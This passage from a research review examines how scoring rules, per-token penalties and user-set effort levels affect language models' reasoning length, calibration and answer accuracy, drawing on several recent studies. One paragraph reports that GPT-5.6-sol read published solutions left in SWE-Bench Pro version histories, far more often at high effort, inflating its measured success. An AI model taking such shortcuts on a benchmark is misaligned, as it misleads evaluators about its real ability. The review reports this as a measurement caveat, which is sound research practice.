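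With the same budget, the two scoring rules produced responses of almost the same length. Removing the length penalty made responses nearly two thirds longer than they were with a budget of 3,072. In tests on an earlier version, Zhuang and colleagues kept the length penalty but replaced the score with random noise, and nearly all responses still finished within the limit. The score did help calibration, which improved more with proper scoring rules than with a reward for accuracy alone.

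These results fit the view that the per-token penalty controls how long a model reasons, while the scoring rule mainly affects the quality of its probabilities. But the comparison used only smooth rules, so it could not show whether a V-shaped rule would lead to more reasoning. The same method would allow a direct test, because the frozen copy already supplies a prior for each question, and the kink could be placed at that prior.

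## What experiments show about reasoning length, stakes and confidence

In theory, adding a proper scoring rule to the correctness reward gives a model an incentive to check its answers as well as find them, so a model trained this way should write longer responses. The token counts that Damani and colleagues published for RLCR appear to support this. On HotpotQA, the model trained on correctness plus the Brier rule used an average of 249 tokens per response, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone.

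### The reward's effect and the prompt's effect

The two models also had different prompts. The RLCR prompt asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing after answering and before stating its confidence. To isolate the prompt's effect, the researchers evaluated each model with and without this request.

| Training reward | Analysis requested | HotpotQA: tokens | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other datasets: tokens | Six other datasets: ECE |
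|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 142 | 0.46 |
| | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 | 221 | 0.39 |
| Correctness plus Brier | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 | 179 | 0.26 |
| | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 | 300 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the request for an analysis adds 132 tokens to one model's output and 136 to the other's, while the reward adds 21 or 25. The request therefore accounts for about 85% of the difference between 249 and 92 tokens. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the reward accounts for more of the difference, about 37%. Even that may be too high, because only the RLCR model had practiced writing such analyses in training. A cleaner test would train each model both with and without the request.

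The reward improves calibration far more than the request does. Without the analysis, the Brier rule lowers the ECE from 0.37 to 0.09 and adds 21 tokens, while the request alone lowers it only to 0.34 and adds 132. So the reward mainly changed which number the model wrote, and only slightly changed how long it reasoned. Similarly, StartLux-Decision's reasoning grew only slightly longer when its developers trained it on a proper score without a length penalty.

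### Confidence as a weight in voting

Calibrated confidence may also help a developer get more accurate answers from the same amount of computation. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. If two responses give answer A with confidence 0.3 each and one gives answer B with confidence 0.9, A wins the ordinary vote by two to one, but B wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.6. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting with the RLCR model was more accurate than both ordinary voting and taking the most confident response.

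The researchers also sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidence levels. This lowered the Brier score only modestly, because the analyses mostly led to similar confidence levels.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no benefit from weighting votes across 280 combinations of voting method, dataset and model, with eight responses per problem. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no weighted vote beat the ordinary one. Weighted and ordinary votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting therefore could not have raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point on average.

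Different sources for the weights may explain the conflict. Althoubi used signals such as token probabilities, response length and hedging words, from models without calibration training. Damani and colleagues used a number trained with the Brier rule. But they reported average accuracy curves, and a small average gain might not have passed Althoubi's stricter test.

### Questions with different point values

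A model that responds to stakes should reason longer where a correct answer is worth more. The length-penalty calculation from the previous section shows by how much. Suppose that after ℓ tokens, another token raises the chance of success by a·e^(−ℓ/s). If several questions share one budget, the expected score is highest when another token is worth the same on every question that receives any. For two questions with the same curve and point values v₁ and v₂, this gives

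ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = s·ln(v₁/v₂).

With s = 500, a question worth 15 points should get about 1,350 more tokens than an equally difficult one worth 1 point.

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rationing with exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. In the prompt, they gave the model each question's point value and the total budget of reasoning tokens, and asked it to maximize its score. A correct answer earned full points and a wrong answer earned none. The researchers built 50 exams of each length and reused them with different point values and question orders. They tested seven models: two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. To estimate the tokens spent on each question, they split the reasoning wherever the model named a new question.

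The table shows how strongly the number of tokens used on a question correlated with three of the question's properties, averaged over the models. For the last row, the researchers drew the point values at random between 1 and 15.

| Property of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
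| Point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly started with the first question and kept going until the budget ran out. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in five-question exams, but on only 40% in 20-question exams. Much of the effort also went to questions the models could not solve. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

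The two DeepSeek-V4 models worked roughly in the printed order even when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first and were worth the most. When told to plan their budget, the smaller models reached more questions, 54% instead of 40% in the longest exams. But the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so planning spread effort more evenly without directing it to the questions worth more points. On short programming puzzles, this correlation was about 0.02.

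Fan and colleagues also compared the exams with having the model answer each question separately, with an equal share of the budget. On average, models scored 2.6 points higher in the exam format with five questions but 5.0 points lower with 20, where all seven did worse than when they answered separately. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of having many questions in one prompt.

These results are strong evidence that the tested models ration tokens badly, but the cause is less clear. A model may understand the point values and still lose track of how many tokens it has used. In Malenfant's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the payoffs closely, but it faced a single choice between two options with stated payoffs. The exams did not include the strongest closed models. They also gave no reward for accurate confidence, so they could not show whether higher stakes lead to more checking.

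### Effort levels chosen by the user

In practice, users choose an effort level, such as low or high, before the model starts, and seldom state point values. Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different effort levels on a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and two sets of agent tasks. The table gives accuracy for three of the models at low effort and at the highest setting tested. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a computer's command line.

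| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% |

More reasoning effort usually helps, especially where low effort leaves many problems unsolved. But cost rises even on tasks that a model already solves at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. The largest cost increase in any comparison was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per agent task instead of 5.4, and cost 4.58 times as much as at low effort.

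Some of the apparent gain from effort came from reading published solutions rather than from better reasoning. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks left the published solution in the project's version history. GPT-5.6-sol read it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at the highest level, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those levels. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59.1% at both levels. This comparison used only 44 tasks, but it shows that accuracy alone can be a poor measure of what extra computation achieves.

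Higher effort produced more checking. In a sample of Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and the highest effort level, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. In tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Checks can still be valuable even when the task fails, if they help the model judge whether it has succeeded. Sun and colleagues recorded only whether the task passed, so their data can't be used to tell whether the checks helped in this way.

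They also tried to match reasoning effort to the task. Letting the model choose its own level from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random. A simpler policy worked better. It starts at the lowest reasoning level and retries at the highest only if an external check finds the result wrong. Compared with always using the highest level, this policy raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Across the eight models, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA.

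This policy has a higher success rate partly because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. Two attempts at the highest level might do as well or better, at a higher price. The savings are more informative, but they depend on an external check, which many users lack. A model with reliable confidence could replace that check by requesting a second attempt whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. In Reinforced Hesitation, abstentions already played this role on logic puzzles.

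Both experiments test incentives that a prompt states or a user sets at answering time. A training reward works differently because it can change a model's behavior even if the model never sees the reward formula. Fan and colleagues' results therefore leave open whether training can teach a model to follow point values. They cite ROI-Reasoning, a method that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared token limit, although in a fixed order. Models also often learn effort levels in training. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3's training penalized responses that exceeded a token budget, and the training of another model, Inkling, paired the requested effort with a penalty for each token. These methods aim to control length rather than to make confidence accurate.

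### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

The evidence on this question looks contradictory. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length, on six datasets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and discrimination. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129. A reasoning model built on the same base had an ECE of 0.042, with almost the same accuracy. (The published figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical throughout, so one set is presumably a copying error. The other models show the same pattern.)

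To see when the improvement occurs, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models but not in the others. The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked the model for its confidence again.

| Removed from the reasoning | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
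|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| All reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Considering other answers matters most for calibration. Explicit reasoning about confidence adds little, which is consistent with the modest effect of the analysis that RLCR asks the model to write. When hedging phrases were removed, the model became overconfident, but its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

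In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the less favorable conclusion that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, the ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

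The result for wrong answers is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at low effort and always states 0.6. At high effort, it answers those 60 and another 20 correctly, and always states 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated overall at both levels, but on the 20 questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the ECE on those questions rises by 20 points. Selecting only wrong answers makes any general rise in confidence look like worse calibration. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of harm because the ECE there rose over all questions.

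If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Longer reasoning improves such a model's calibration only if it raises accuracy more than confidence. If the GPQA figures are in percentage points, confidence rose by about 5 points on GPQA, half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, reasoning cannot supply facts that a model lacks, but it can make an answer seem better supported.

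Another difference is that Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that already do. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. The most plausible reading is that confidence becomes more accurate when reasoning brings up rival answers, and that further reasoning without new alternatives or information helps little.

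Having a model review its reasoning can improve calibration if it looks for errors. Mei and colleagues gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws before stating a new confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Asking the model to reconsider without telling it to look for flaws slightly increased the average expected calibration error (ECE).

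In newer work, Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons across datasets and model sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one mathematics test. Agreement among several responses is thus weaker evidence that they are correct when a reasoning model may be wrong. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model got right in fewer than half its attempts, from 37% to 14% on average.

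Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues, in which step-by-step reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since confidence in right answers often starts close to 1. Neither study establishes how effort affects stated confidence in the leading models of 2026. The audit that found GPT-5.6-sol overconfident did not isolate the effect of effort.

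### Length as a signal of doubt

The length of a model's reasoning can indicate whether its answer is right. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, treated shorter reasoning as a sign of higher confidence. Across six reasoning models and ten datasets, reasoning length and stated confidence had average AUROCs within two to three points of each other on a 100-point scale. The two signals overlap only partly, and adding them together on a common scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

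Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to reasoning training, because length was much less informative in the original models. The signal remained after they accounted for question difficulty and for a known bias of GRPO toward long responses. Tokens at which the model could easily have continued in another direction, such as "maybe" and "wait", seem to explain much of it. Althoubi disputes the role of training. Switching reasoning on or off did not change the signal on open-ended mathematics, and the strongest result in that study, an AUROC of 0.965, came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi suggests that the format of the answers explains the difference.

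Reasoning length is better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones in groups than individually. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median reasoning length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for correct answers, depending on the benchmark, but the two sets of lengths overlapped heavily. *SELFDOUBT* reports that neither length nor stated confidence is a consistent signal across models, and instead compares a model's expressions of doubt with its explicit checks. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more hedging words for its length on one set of puzzles, but found no clear difference on a second kind of task.

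Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, so these findings don't show that longer reasoning causes errors. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on the same questions usually rises with effort. If a penalty on tokens shortens reasoning most on hard questions, length will be a weaker sign of which answers to doubt, and users will depend more on stated confidence.

### The missing experiment

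No published study appears to have varied both the scoring rule and the token price while measuring accuracy, calibration and length. Existing work usually covers two of the three outcomes. Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, for example, combine accuracy and length in a single score,

accuracy − 10·ln(T/10,000 + 1),

where accuracy is in percent and T is the average number of tokens. GPT-5.5 reached 86.0% with 4,692 tokens at medium effort and 90.0% with 13,271 tokens at very high effort. The medium setting ranks higher, at 82.2 against 81.6, but the order would reverse if the factor of 10 were below about 8.7. The score takes no account of stated confidence, so a model gains nothing from spending tokens to discover that its answer is doubtful.

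A direct test could train the same model separately with each of four rewards: correctness alone, correctness plus the Brier rule, the abstention payoff, and correctness plus a V-shaped rule with its kink at each question's estimated prior. The rewards would have the same range, and each would be combined with four per-token penalties, including zero. Three runs of each combination would make 48 training runs, which is feasible with a small model.

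These results suggest several precautions. Every model should have the same prompt in training and evaluation, because the request for an analysis accounted for most of the extra tokens in RLCR on HotpotQA. The algorithm should not divide by each group's standard deviation, which would change the effective penalty per token from question to question. The researchers should separately count tokens before and after the first complete answer, to distinguish solving from checking as far as possible. Because the abstention payoff does not train the model's stated confidence, they should also compare how well each model decides whether to answer at a common threshold.

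The theory predicts that as the penalty per token rises, a model rewarded only for correctness will be the first to stop making checks that leave its answer unchanged. A model rewarded for correctness plus a Brier score should stop next, and a model trained with the abstention payoff should stop last on questions near the payoff's threshold, as in the earlier example of solving and checking. If the checks instead disappear at the same penalty under all three rewards, the prediction is wrong, and the choice of scoring rule has little influence on how much a model checks.
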